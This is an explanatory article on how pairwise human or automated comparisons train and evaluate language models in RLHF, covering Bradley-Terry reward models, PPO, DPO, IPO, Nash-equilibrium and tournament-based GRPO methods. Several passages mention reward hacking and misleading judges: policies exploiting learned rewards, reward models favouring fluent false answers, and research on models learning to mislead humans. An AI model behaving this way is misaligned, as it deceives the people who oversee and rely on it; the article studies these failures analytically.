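# Pairwise comparisons as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback

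## How comparisons of model outputs become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Today it is mainly used on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. These models first learn to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, which makes them fluent but leaves them prone to ignoring instructions and inventing facts. Developers then sample several outputs for the same prompt and ask people which are better. They train a second model on these judgements to give any output a numerical score, and adjust the language model until its outputs score higher. They often repeat the process with judgements of the new outputs.

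A comparison is a judgement of which of two outputs is better. The judge is usually a person, but sometimes another language model, called an automated judge. The policy is the language model being trained, and the reward model is the model that scores its outputs. Developers also use comparisons after training to check whether the policy improved.

### Origins

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a method for deriving scores from paired comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to train neural networks. People watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots or Atari games and picked the better clip. The standard tasks had a built-in score that the learner never saw, so the researchers could use it to check the results independently of the human judgments. With 700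 human comparisons, the simulated robots nearly matched what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the real score. Another 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task that had no built-in score.

At OpenAI, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to the language model GPT-2, using about 5,000 judgements to change the style of its prose and 60,000 to teach it to summarise. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) repeated the summarisation work with larger models and much closer supervision of the judges. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) then extended the method from summaries to almost anything a customer might type. Judges preferred the resulting model,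 InstructGPT, to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. At Anthropic, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) built a chat assistant in much the same way. A recent survey for statisticians, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), still presents InstructGPT's sequence of stages as the standard pipeline.

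### Why developers ask "which is better?"

No program can compute how good a poem or an explanation is, so the training signal has to come from people. Developers usually start by paying people to write example answers for the policy to imitate, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning. But good answers are slow and expensive to write. The machine-learning researcher Lambert points out in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that judging is far easier than writing, and that someone who could not produce a good answer can often still recognise the better of two.

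People could also score each output, say from 1 to 7, but Christiano and colleagues found it much easier to get consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Ziegler and colleagues had the same experience when they asked for an absolute number. A recent textbook, *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), still gives inconsistent ratings as the reason for comparing pairs.

Older experiments support this. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran a variety of tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Comparisons were less noisy than scores and typically faster to collect. But each comparison carried less information, so comparing gave the smaller error only where its noise was low enough. To study the learning problem separately from human judgment, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that had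 access to the true score. On the robot tasks, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than one fitted to scores, probably because the scores varied widely in scale. On the Atari games, neither format was consistently better.

Comparisons and ratings can measure different qualities, so a comparison is not simply a less noisy rating. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both for the same answers and checked whether the ratings implied the same preference as the direct comparison. Ratings and comparisons disagreed in 58% of cases for human judges and 59.4% for an automated judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The test was strict, since it counted a tie on one side and a preference on the other as disagreement. But some of the disagreement arose because judges applied different criteria in the two tasks. In one case, people gave the denser answer a higher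 rating but chose the more accurate one when they saw the two together.

### What the judge sees and decides

In Bai and colleagues' interface, a worker chatted with the assistant about any text-based task. At each turn the interface showed two responses, and the worker picked the more helpful and honest one, which then continued the conversation. (In a separate exercise, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response.) The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the researchers discarded the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equally strong.

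One example of such a decision comes from a public dataset, and Liu and colleagues use it throughout their paper. The user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advises checking a recent source. The judge preferred the second answer. The record does not include the reason, which could have been the correct name, the polite caution or the greater length.

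For InstructGPT, OpenAI had about 40 contractors, selected by a screening test, rate each output from 1 to 7 and answer yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. The contractors then ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ranking gathers comparisons efficiently because K outputs contain K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give six comparisons and nine give 36.

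The judges' instructions also affected what counted as "better", and this changed between training and evaluation. While collecting training data, Ouyang and colleagues told judges to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluation, the researchers reversed the order because truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about.

Judges often disagree about which of two outputs is better, though they agree more than the 50% of the time expected from guessing. The InstructGPT contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation project, the researchers also agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and the hired judges agreed with the researchers 77% of the time. Bai and colleagues did not select workers for agreement, and their workers agreed with Anthropic's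 researchers only about 63% of the time.

### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model is the formula that turns these choices into numbers. It starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden strength, a positive number, and that the chance of item 1 beating item 2 is its share of their combined strength. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, sets out the usual next step, which is to write each strength as *e* raised to the power of a score. The score can then be any number, positive or negative, and the formula becomes

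$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two outputs for it, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score of output *y*. The left-hand side is the probability that a judge prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂. The logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)), is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Dividing the top and bottom of the first form by *e*^(*r*(*x*, *y*₁)) gives the second.

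Suppose the answer naming Ramaphosa has a score of 1.2 and the answer naming Zuma has 0.2. Their strengths are *e*^1.2 = 3.32 and *e*^0.2 = 1.22, so the first answer should win 3.32/(3.32 + 1.22), or 73%, of comparisons. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Comparisons therefore don't determine a zero point, and developers have to choose one. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

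The reward model itself is a language model with its last layer replaced. In place of a prediction of the next word, the new layer produces a single number for a prompt and a complete output. Its internal settings, θ, start out knowing nothing about preferences. Training adjusts them to minimise the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

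where *D* is the set of collected comparisons, *y*_w is the output that won, *y*_l the output that lost, *r*_θ the score under the current settings, and 𝔼 an average over the whole set. The logarithm is the natural one. The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to what the judge in fact chose.

With scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the loss is −log 0.73 = 0.31 if the first answer wins and −log 0.27 = 1.31 if the second wins. The less expected result also produces a larger correction. The gradient widens the gap between the scores with a magnitude of 0.27 when the first answer wins and narrows it with a magnitude of 0.73 when the second wins. These effects balance when the first answer wins 73% of the time, so the size of the gap comes to reflect how consistently judges choose one answer over the other. An answer that is only slightly better can earn a large gap if everyone notices the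 difference, while a grave error that few judges notice hardly changes the score.

Human judges also make random mistakes, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random guesses. For InstructGPT, reward models trained on comparisons from four-fifths of the judges predicted those judges' choices 72% of the time and the remaining judges' choices 70% of the time. These rates are close to the rate at which the judges agreed with one another, so there was little room for better predictions.

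### Training the policy against the scores

Once the reward model is trained, people no longer need to read each output. The policy generates a complete response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. All the language-model projects described here used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which keeps each update small.

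Chasing the score alone would be risky. The reward model has only seen outputs of a certain kind, and its scores for very different text may mean nothing. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, and maximise

$$J(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{X},\; y\sim \pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right].$$

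The policy is π_φ, with adjustable settings φ, and π_φ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that it writes *y* in response to *x*. The starting model, π_ref, is usually produced by supervised fine-tuning and stays fixed. 𝒳 is the set of prompts, and β is a positive number that sets the weight of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For example, say β is 0.1 and an output has a score of 1.2. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write that output, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3 and the net reward is about 0.9.

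Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to make the policy less likely to collapse onto one kind of answer and to keep outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. Ziegler and colleagues asked judges only about style and relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

β sets how strongly the penalty restrains the policy. Ziegler and colleagues note that in the ideal solution, the probability of each output is proportional to its starting probability multiplied by *e*^(*r*/β). At β = 0.1, the value they used for news summaries, a one-point lead in score multiplies an output's odds against its rival by *e*^10, or about 22,000. A one-point lead corresponds to judges favouring the output about 73% of the time, yet the ideal policy would almost never give the rival. Actual training stops well short of this ideal, but it still pushes a modest preference among judges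 towards a near-uniform habit in the model, whether or not the preference was wise.

Developers collect comparisons again because the changed policy writes things the reward model has never seen. When Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model only to early comparisons in the game of Pong, the resulting player sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, so rallies went on endlessly. Ziegler and colleagues gathered judgements continuously during training, which made software faults and careless judges hard to catch in time. They recommended collecting judgements in batches, and Stiennon and colleagues did so. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. In the InstructGPT project, most comparisons came from the supervised models and only some from later policies.

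### The same formula in evaluation

After training the policy, developers usually run more comparisons to check whether it improved. The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins against a stated baseline. Stiennon and colleagues used human-written summaries as the baseline, and Ouyang and colleagues used their largest supervised model.

With many models to rank, developers convert win rates into Elo scores, after the rating system that Arpad Elo devised for chess. If models A and B have ratings *E*_A and *E*_B, the expected win rate of A is

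$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}.$$

Elo scoring is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. One point of reward, the gap between the two answers about the South African president, corresponds to 400/log 10, or about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues use this conversion and describe win fractions, Elo scores and reward-model scores as conceptually "interchangeable".

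| Gap in reward | Expected win rate | Gap in Elo points | Loss if the favourite wins | Loss if the favourite loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 87 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 73% | 174 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 347 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 521 | 0.05 | 3.05 |

Comparisons provide a reliable reward only while the reward model accurately predicts which output people prefer. Bai and colleagues tested their model's predictions on new comparisons and found them accurate for helpfulness, but saw serious failures once training raised scores much further.

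Public leaderboards work on the same principle. Arena, the best known, ranks models by its users' votes. Liu and colleagues stress that training and arena-style evaluation have the same statistical structure. They sometimes use the same data too, since researchers have fitted reward models to Arena votes.

The measured advantage of training on comparisons can depend on whether the evaluation also uses comparisons. Bansal and colleagues fitted one reward model to ratings and another to comparisons, and used each to pick the best of several outputs from the same language model. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the comparison-based system led the original model by 11.2 points and the rating-based system led it by 5.3. When people evaluated by rating, the leads were nearly equal, at 4 and 5 points respectively. Someone who ran only the first evaluation would have concluded that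 training on comparisons was twice as effective.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT with judges who had produced none of the training data. These judges preferred it at about the same rate as the original ones, so the policy had not merely adapted to the quirks of a few contractors. But the new judges came from the same vendors and read the outputs in the same way, so they would tend to miss the same kinds of error. On several public tests with known answers, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, RLHF made the model worse than GPT-3. The researchers repaired most of the damage by mixing some of the original text prediction back into training. Judges' preferences barely changed between the versions with and without this fix, so the researchers could not have found the problem from the win rate.

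### True quality, judged quality and learned reward

True quality, judged quality and learned reward are easily confused. True quality is what the developer wants from an output, such as a correct answer or a program that works, whether or not a judge notices it. Judged quality is how good the output looks to the judge. Learned reward is the reward model's estimate of judged quality. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) draw the same distinction with three reward functions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They observe that human ratings are flawed because of haste and bias, and that a reward model fitted to those ratings inherits these flaws.

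*RLHF Deciphered* (2024) identifies an implicit assumption in the method, that a hidden "oracular" reward governs people's feedback and serves as the gold standard for both training and evaluation. If this were true, judges would be noisy but basically right, and collecting more comparisons would fix most problems. But more comparisons cannot fix an error that most judges make.

Bai and colleagues told workers that lying is not helpful and asked them to reward only honest answers. The workers still often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, although such falsehoods are very easy to check. A reward model that fits their comparisons well will reproduce this gap between true and judged quality.

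Their reward models also failed a test that Anthropic's researchers had written by hand. In the test, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other response is fluent and detailed but gives the wrong number of electors, and the reward models scored it much higher. Bai and colleagues suspect that this happened because the models had trained only on machine-written text. If so, the learned reward differed from human judgments of quality, although a hurried worker might well have made the same choice.

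The two gaps call for different checks. Fresh comparisons can reveal that the learned reward has drifted from judged quality, and a second reward model can do the same to a degree. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained policies against one model and scored them with the other. The two models' scores stayed close up to about 150,000 training samples and then diverged. But both halves came from the same workers, so any tendency to favor responses with dead links would be present in both, and this check would not reveal it.

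When the same people supply a model's training signal and evaluate the model, the evaluation can share the training signal's mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues warned in 2019 that this kind of evaluation is "perilous", because success shows only that the model has satisfied those people. Their judges preferred the model's summaries to those written by people, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences, which are easy to check for accuracy. Detecting a shared error requires a measure of quality that does not depend on the same judges, such as the hidden score of an Atari game, a set of tests that a program must pass, or an answer key drawn up by readers with no time limit.

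## Methods of training on comparisons

The InstructGPT pipeline is one of several ways to use comparisons to train a policy. Developers can also train the policy on the comparisons directly, have policies compete with each other, or have an automated judge rank a new batch of answers at every step. The methods differ in where the judge's preferences enter training and whether training can use new judgements as the policy changes.

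### Scoring answers with a reward model

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, but a reward model gives a single score to the finished answer. Policy-gradient methods turn that score into an update. Developers sample an answer, subtract a baseline from its score, and move the policy's settings in the direction

$$\big(r_\theta(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\phi \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x), \qquad \log \pi_\phi(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi_\phi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

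The baseline *b*(*x*) estimates the score that the policy usually gets on this prompt, *y*_t is the answer's *t*-th token, and *y*_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before it. The gradient ∇ gives the direction in which the answer's log-probability rises fastest. The score minus the baseline is called the advantage. A positive advantage makes every token of the answer more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. All tokens share the same advantage in this simple form, so training on a good answer with one wrong date also makes the wrong date more likely.

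One way to get a baseline is to sample several answers and use the average score of the others. Suppose four answers to a prompt score 1.2, 0.8, 0.2 and −0.2. The other three answers average 0.27 for the first, so its advantage is 0.93. The remaining advantages are 0.4, −0.4 and −0.93. This method is an old algorithm called REINFORCE with a "leave-one-out" baseline. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, instead trains another network, the critic, to predict the score. It also keeps updates small by maximising

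$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

where *A* is the advantage and ρ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the answer was sampled. If ε is 0.2, a good answer stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%.

In this method, the judge's preferences affect training only through the reward model. The model scores new answers by extrapolating from judgements people have already made, so developers can update the preferences it reflects only by refitting it on new comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did.

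### Training on the comparisons directly

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. The DPO loss can be derived from the KL-penalised objective in a few steps.

As Ziegler and colleagues noted, the ideal policy reweights the starting model by the exponential of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

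*Z*(*x*) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Putting this expression into the objective for any policy π gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big]=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

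The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two policies are the same, so π* is the optimal policy.

Nobody can compute *Z*(*x*), because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and *Z*(*x*) cancels in the subtraction. What remains is a formula for the judge's choices that contains only policy probabilities. DPO puts the policy in training, π_φ, in the place of π* and applies the usual loss for comparisons:

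$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting model, so both logarithms are zero and the formula gives the winner a 50% chance. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability while halving the loser's, the difference in brackets is 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.14, and the predicted chance rises only to 53%. For the predicted chance to reach 73%, training has to multiply the ratio of the winner's probability to the loser's by about 22,000, as in the ideal solution of the original objective.

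The judge's preferences enter training through the loss. In the standard form, developers fix the set of comparisons before training, so no judge sees what the policy writes as it changes. In online training, developers update the preferences by sampling new pairs from the current policy and having a judge compare them. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how overoptimisation would appear without an explicit reward model.

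#### A limit on the gap

Most pairs in a dataset have been judged only once, and a single judgement looks like a 100% preference. The DPO loss for such a pair keeps falling however wide the gap between winner and loser grows. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), when preferences are nearly deterministic, DPO can overfit the comparisons and in effect ignore the KL penalty. A separately fitted reward model tends to smooth out such extremes. DPO has no such model and so loses this protection, according to *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024).

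Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO) to deal with this. IPO replaces the Bradley-Terry score with the probability of winning and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where μ is a fixed opponent, often the starting model, and τ plays the role of β. A win probability cannot exceed 1, so no answer can earn an unlimited reward. The best policy has the same form as before, with the win probability in place of the score. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) sets out the next step: for any two answers, the logarithm of their odds should shift from the starting model's value by the difference in their win probabilities, divided by τ. With one recorded win per pair, this leads to the loss

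$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^{2}.$$

IPO does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. Its derivation counts each comparison in both orders, with a target of 1/τ in one order and 0 in the other, which average to 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the winner's odds against the loser by *e*^5, or about 148, and the loss rises if the policy goes past that increase. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, reports a small synthetic experiment in which DPO was prone to overfitting and IPO could avoid it.

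The fixed target also has drawbacks. If the starting model favours the loser by a factor of more than 148, a policy that fits the IPO target perfectly will still favour the loser. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves the general result. *Preference as Reward* adds that both IPO and DPO control only the ratio between the two answers. Training can make both answers much less probable, and the lost probability goes to answers that no judge has compared.

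#### The two routes on the same comparisons

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) compares DPO, PPO and REINFORCE, each used to train Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests, the starting model scored 55.7, the best DPO version 52.9, PPO 58.6 and REINFORCE 85.0. On AlpacaEval, which corrects for the length of answers, the starting model scored 38.1 and REINFORCE 57.6. The researchers attribute REINFORCE's lead over PPO to its leave-one-out baseline, since the critic that PPO uses instead can be biased and unstable. However, REINFORCE also sampled four times as many answers per step as PPO. DPO was at a disadvantage too, because it learned only from the comparisons, while the reward model used for PPO and REINFORCE had also learned from ratings.

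A version of GPT-4 judged all of these results. REINFORCE hardly changed the model's scores on tests with fixed answers. General knowledge went from 82.2 to 82.4 and school mathematics from 91.6 to 90.9, while programming rose from 80.5 to 83.5. These tests measure different abilities from Arena Hard, so the judged gain could still be real, but they don't independently support a gain of that size.

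### When preferences form a cycle

The Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a single score, but single scores cannot represent some sets of preferences. Suppose a third of the judges rank three answers A, B, C; another third rank them B, C, A; and the rest rank them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, but A beats B in two-thirds of comparisons, B beats C in two-thirds, and C beats A in two-thirds. The scores would have to satisfy *r*(A) > *r*(B) > *r*(C) > *r*(A), which is impossible.

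A reward model fitted to equal numbers of all three comparisons would give the answers equal scores and predict that each answer has a 50% chance of beating any other. If the developers had collected only A against B and B against C, the model would fit a score gap of log 2 for each pair and predict that A beats C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. The learned reward would therefore depend on which pairs the developers collected.

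Game-theoretic methods replace the single score with a preference model that takes two answers together and estimates the chance that one beats the other. They then look for a policy that no other policy can beat more than half the time when each proposes an answer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls this policy a Nash equilibrium or von Neumann winner. In the example, a policy that always gives A loses to one that always gives C, but a policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins exactly half of its comparisons against any opponent.

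Equilibrium training can give a different result from ordinary reward training when preferences form an uneven cycle. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% and C beats A 60%. Against the other two answers, A wins 65% of comparisons on average, C wins 50% and B wins 35%. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each pair would rank A first. At equilibrium, the policy gives C two-thirds of the time, and A and B one-sixth each. A's large margin over B matters little when the opponent seldom offers B, and C usually beats A.

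Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, object that preparing for a worst-case opponent is more pessimistic than maximising a reward and may not be the right goal for a generative model, whose users are not playing against it.

#### Finding the equilibrium

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) adds a KL penalty for both players:

$$P_\tau(\pi\succ\pi')=P(\pi\succ\pi')-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

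At each step, the Nash-MD algorithm blends the current policy with the starting model and raises the probability of answers that tend to beat those of the blend. In the simplified setting where convergence has been proved, the policy's distance to the Nash equilibrium shrinks in proportion to one over the number of steps.

In self-play, a policy is trained against itself. If each update moves the policy all the way to the best reply to its current behaviour, training can go round forever. This happens when the best reply to A is C, the best reply to C is B, and the best reply to B is A. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) avoids this by also penalising movement away from the current policy. According to *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), minimising the IPO loss on fresh comparisons of the policy's own answers is equivalent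 to finding a Nash equilibrium by self-play.

These methods use the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another, and they need new judgements throughout training because the opponent changes. A preference model or automated judge can supply them immediately. These judgements reflect people's current preferences only if someone refits the model on new human comparisons. Reaching an equilibrium also doesn't correct errors that most judges make, so an attractive falsehood that most of them prefer still wins.

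The gain over ordinary RLHF depends on how cyclic the preferences are. Koriyama and Liang prove that the two approaches have the same solution when the preference model is a difference of scores. When the cyclic part is small, the first step of a natural algorithm for finding the equilibrium nearly reproduces RLHF, with each answer's average advantage over the starting model's answers as the reward. The cyclic part first affects the second step, and further steps add little. These theorems take the preferences as given, so they don't show how often human judgements of chatbot answers form cycles.

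*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) plays the game without changing the policy's weights. It samples *N* answers from the starting model, has a preference model compare them, and calculates an equilibrium over those answers alone. This takes on the order of *N*² comparisons for each prompt, as does training on groups of answers.

### Ranking groups of answers

Several methods from 2026 build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that needs no critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and calculates each advantage from the group's own rewards:

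$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_N)}.$$

The method works well in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. For open-ended tasks, developers often have an automated judge score each answer, but this causes trouble as the policy improves. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes scores bunched between 0.8 and 0.9 out of 1. When the judge scored one answer repeatedly, its scores varied about as much as they did between different answers. Dividing by the standard deviation then magnifies this noise. Scores of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 produce the same advantages (−1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41) as scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8.

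One remedy is to compare the answers with each other. Suppose the policy writes four travel plans, W, X, Y and Z, and an automated judge compares all six pairs. W wins three times, X twice, Y once and Z never. Their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.37. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Training makes W much more likely, X somewhat more likely, and the other two less likely. ArenaRL turns ranks into rewards with the formula 1 − rank/(*N* − 1), where the best answer has rank 0. In this example, those rewards equal the win rates.

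These rewards do not measure absolute quality. The best of four plans gets a reward of 1 even if all four are bad, and four nearly equal plans still get widely spaced rewards. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Tournament-GRPO* that developers therefore cannot tell from the reward curve whether the policy is still improving.

#### Cheaper than comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group size. A knockout tournament among *N* answers takes only *N* − 1 comparisons, but its result depends on how the answers are paired. Tournament-GRPO gives an answer one point for each win. If four answers rank W, X, Y, Z from best to worst, and W meets Z and X meets Y in the first round, then W gets 2 points, X gets 1, and Y and Z get none. If W meets X first instead, X gets none and Y gets 1. Yang and colleagues therefore reshuffle and repeat the tournament,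 add up the points, and rescale them to run from 0 to 1. They also tried groups of four in which two answers advance.

ArenaRL uses seeding to decide which answers meet in its knockout tournament. The policy writes one answer by always choosing its most probable next token, and the judge compares every other answer with this one. The results determine the seeds, and the strongest seed meets the weakest in the first round. For *N* answers, seeding and knockout together take 2*N* − 2 comparisons. The judge reads each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position.

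Song, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IRPM*, went back to one score per answer, but trained the judge on human comparisons. Their judge writes a critique and then a score from 0 to 10. For each human comparison, they sample several scores for each answer. A winner's score gets a reward of +1 if it is above the loser's average, and a loser's score gets +1 if it is below the winner's average; otherwise the reward is −1. If the winner receives 6, 7, 7 and 8, and the loser 4, 5, 6 and 7.5, only the 7.5 gets −1, because it is above the winner's average of 7. They then train the judge on these rewards with GRPO. When they instead used the Bradley-Terry win probability as the reward, the judge kept pushing its scores further apart and training collapsed.

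| Answers per prompt | All pairs | ArenaRL (seeding and knockout) | Tournament-GRPO, one knockout | Tournament-GRPO, three knockouts | IRPM (single scores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 8 | 28 | 14 | 7 | 21 | 8 |
| 16 | 120 | 30 | 15 | 45 | 16 |

The table counts pairs or single scores. ArenaRL judges each pair twice, so it makes twice as many judgements as the table shows. For a group of four, seeding takes no fewer comparisons than comparing all pairs.

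In all three methods, the automated judge assesses the policy's current answers at every step, but the judge does not change. Human preferences enter through the judge's earlier training and the written criteria it receives, or, in IRPM, through about 21,000 human comparisons collected beforehand.

#### Gains, and who measured them

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips and write research reports, and measured its win rate against a fixed set of answers from stronger models. On travel planning, seeded knockouts with groups of eight led to a 32.5% win rate. Comparing all pairs took more comparisons and led to almost the same rate, 32.9%. With groups of 16, seeded knockouts reached 41.8%, compared with 16.4% for GRPO on single scores. On research reports, the win rates were 64.3% for seeded knockouts and 25.2% for GRPO.

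Qwen3-Max was the judge during training. In the evaluation, Zhang and colleagues averaged the verdicts of Qwen3-Max and Claude-4-Sonnet, so the training judge supplied half of the result. The average doesn't show whether the gain was equally large under Claude-4-Sonnet. The automated verdicts agreed with human ones 73.9% of the time, which the researchers take as evidence against overfitting to the judge. But an overall agreement rate cannot rule out overfitting, because the disagreements might mostly favour ArenaRL. Two other differences complicate the comparison with GRPO. During training, ArenaRL's judge was given the reasoning and the use of tools, while GRPO's judge was given only the final answer. The GRPO model also produced a valid research report for only 17% of prompts, against 99% for ArenaRL, and the win rates cover valid reports only.

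Whether a report was completed can at least be checked without relying on a judge's taste, as can whether a search found the right place on a map. Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy improved, apparently from 75% to 83%, on search tasks with explicit criteria from Alibaba's map service.

Yang and colleagues used the same model, Qwen2.5-72B, to train and to grade. After one pass through the data, comparing all pairs scored 46.25 on a benchmark of research reports. Three repeated knockout tournaments scored 52.28 with a quarter fewer judgements, and training took 68 hours instead of 89. Four knockouts scored only 46.33, so more repetition did not reliably help. After a second pass, the best of ten tournament settings scored 55.09. The abstract gives its lead over the strongest alternative as 4.52 points, but that is the lead over comparing all pairs. GDPO, a method based on single scores,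 did slightly better at 50.71, so the lead is 4.38 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

They also had Qwen3-30B, a judge not used in training, grade the models from the first pass. Every tournament version beat every alternative, scoring between 38.6 and 43.1, against 35.5 for the all-pairs method. The advantage therefore did not come entirely from fitting one judge's preferences, although the two judges belong to the same model family and may share errors. The tournament versions used groups of four, and both judges ranked those with two or four repeats of the tournament above those with one or three. On a separate medical benchmark, the best tournament version led the all-pairs method by less than a point.

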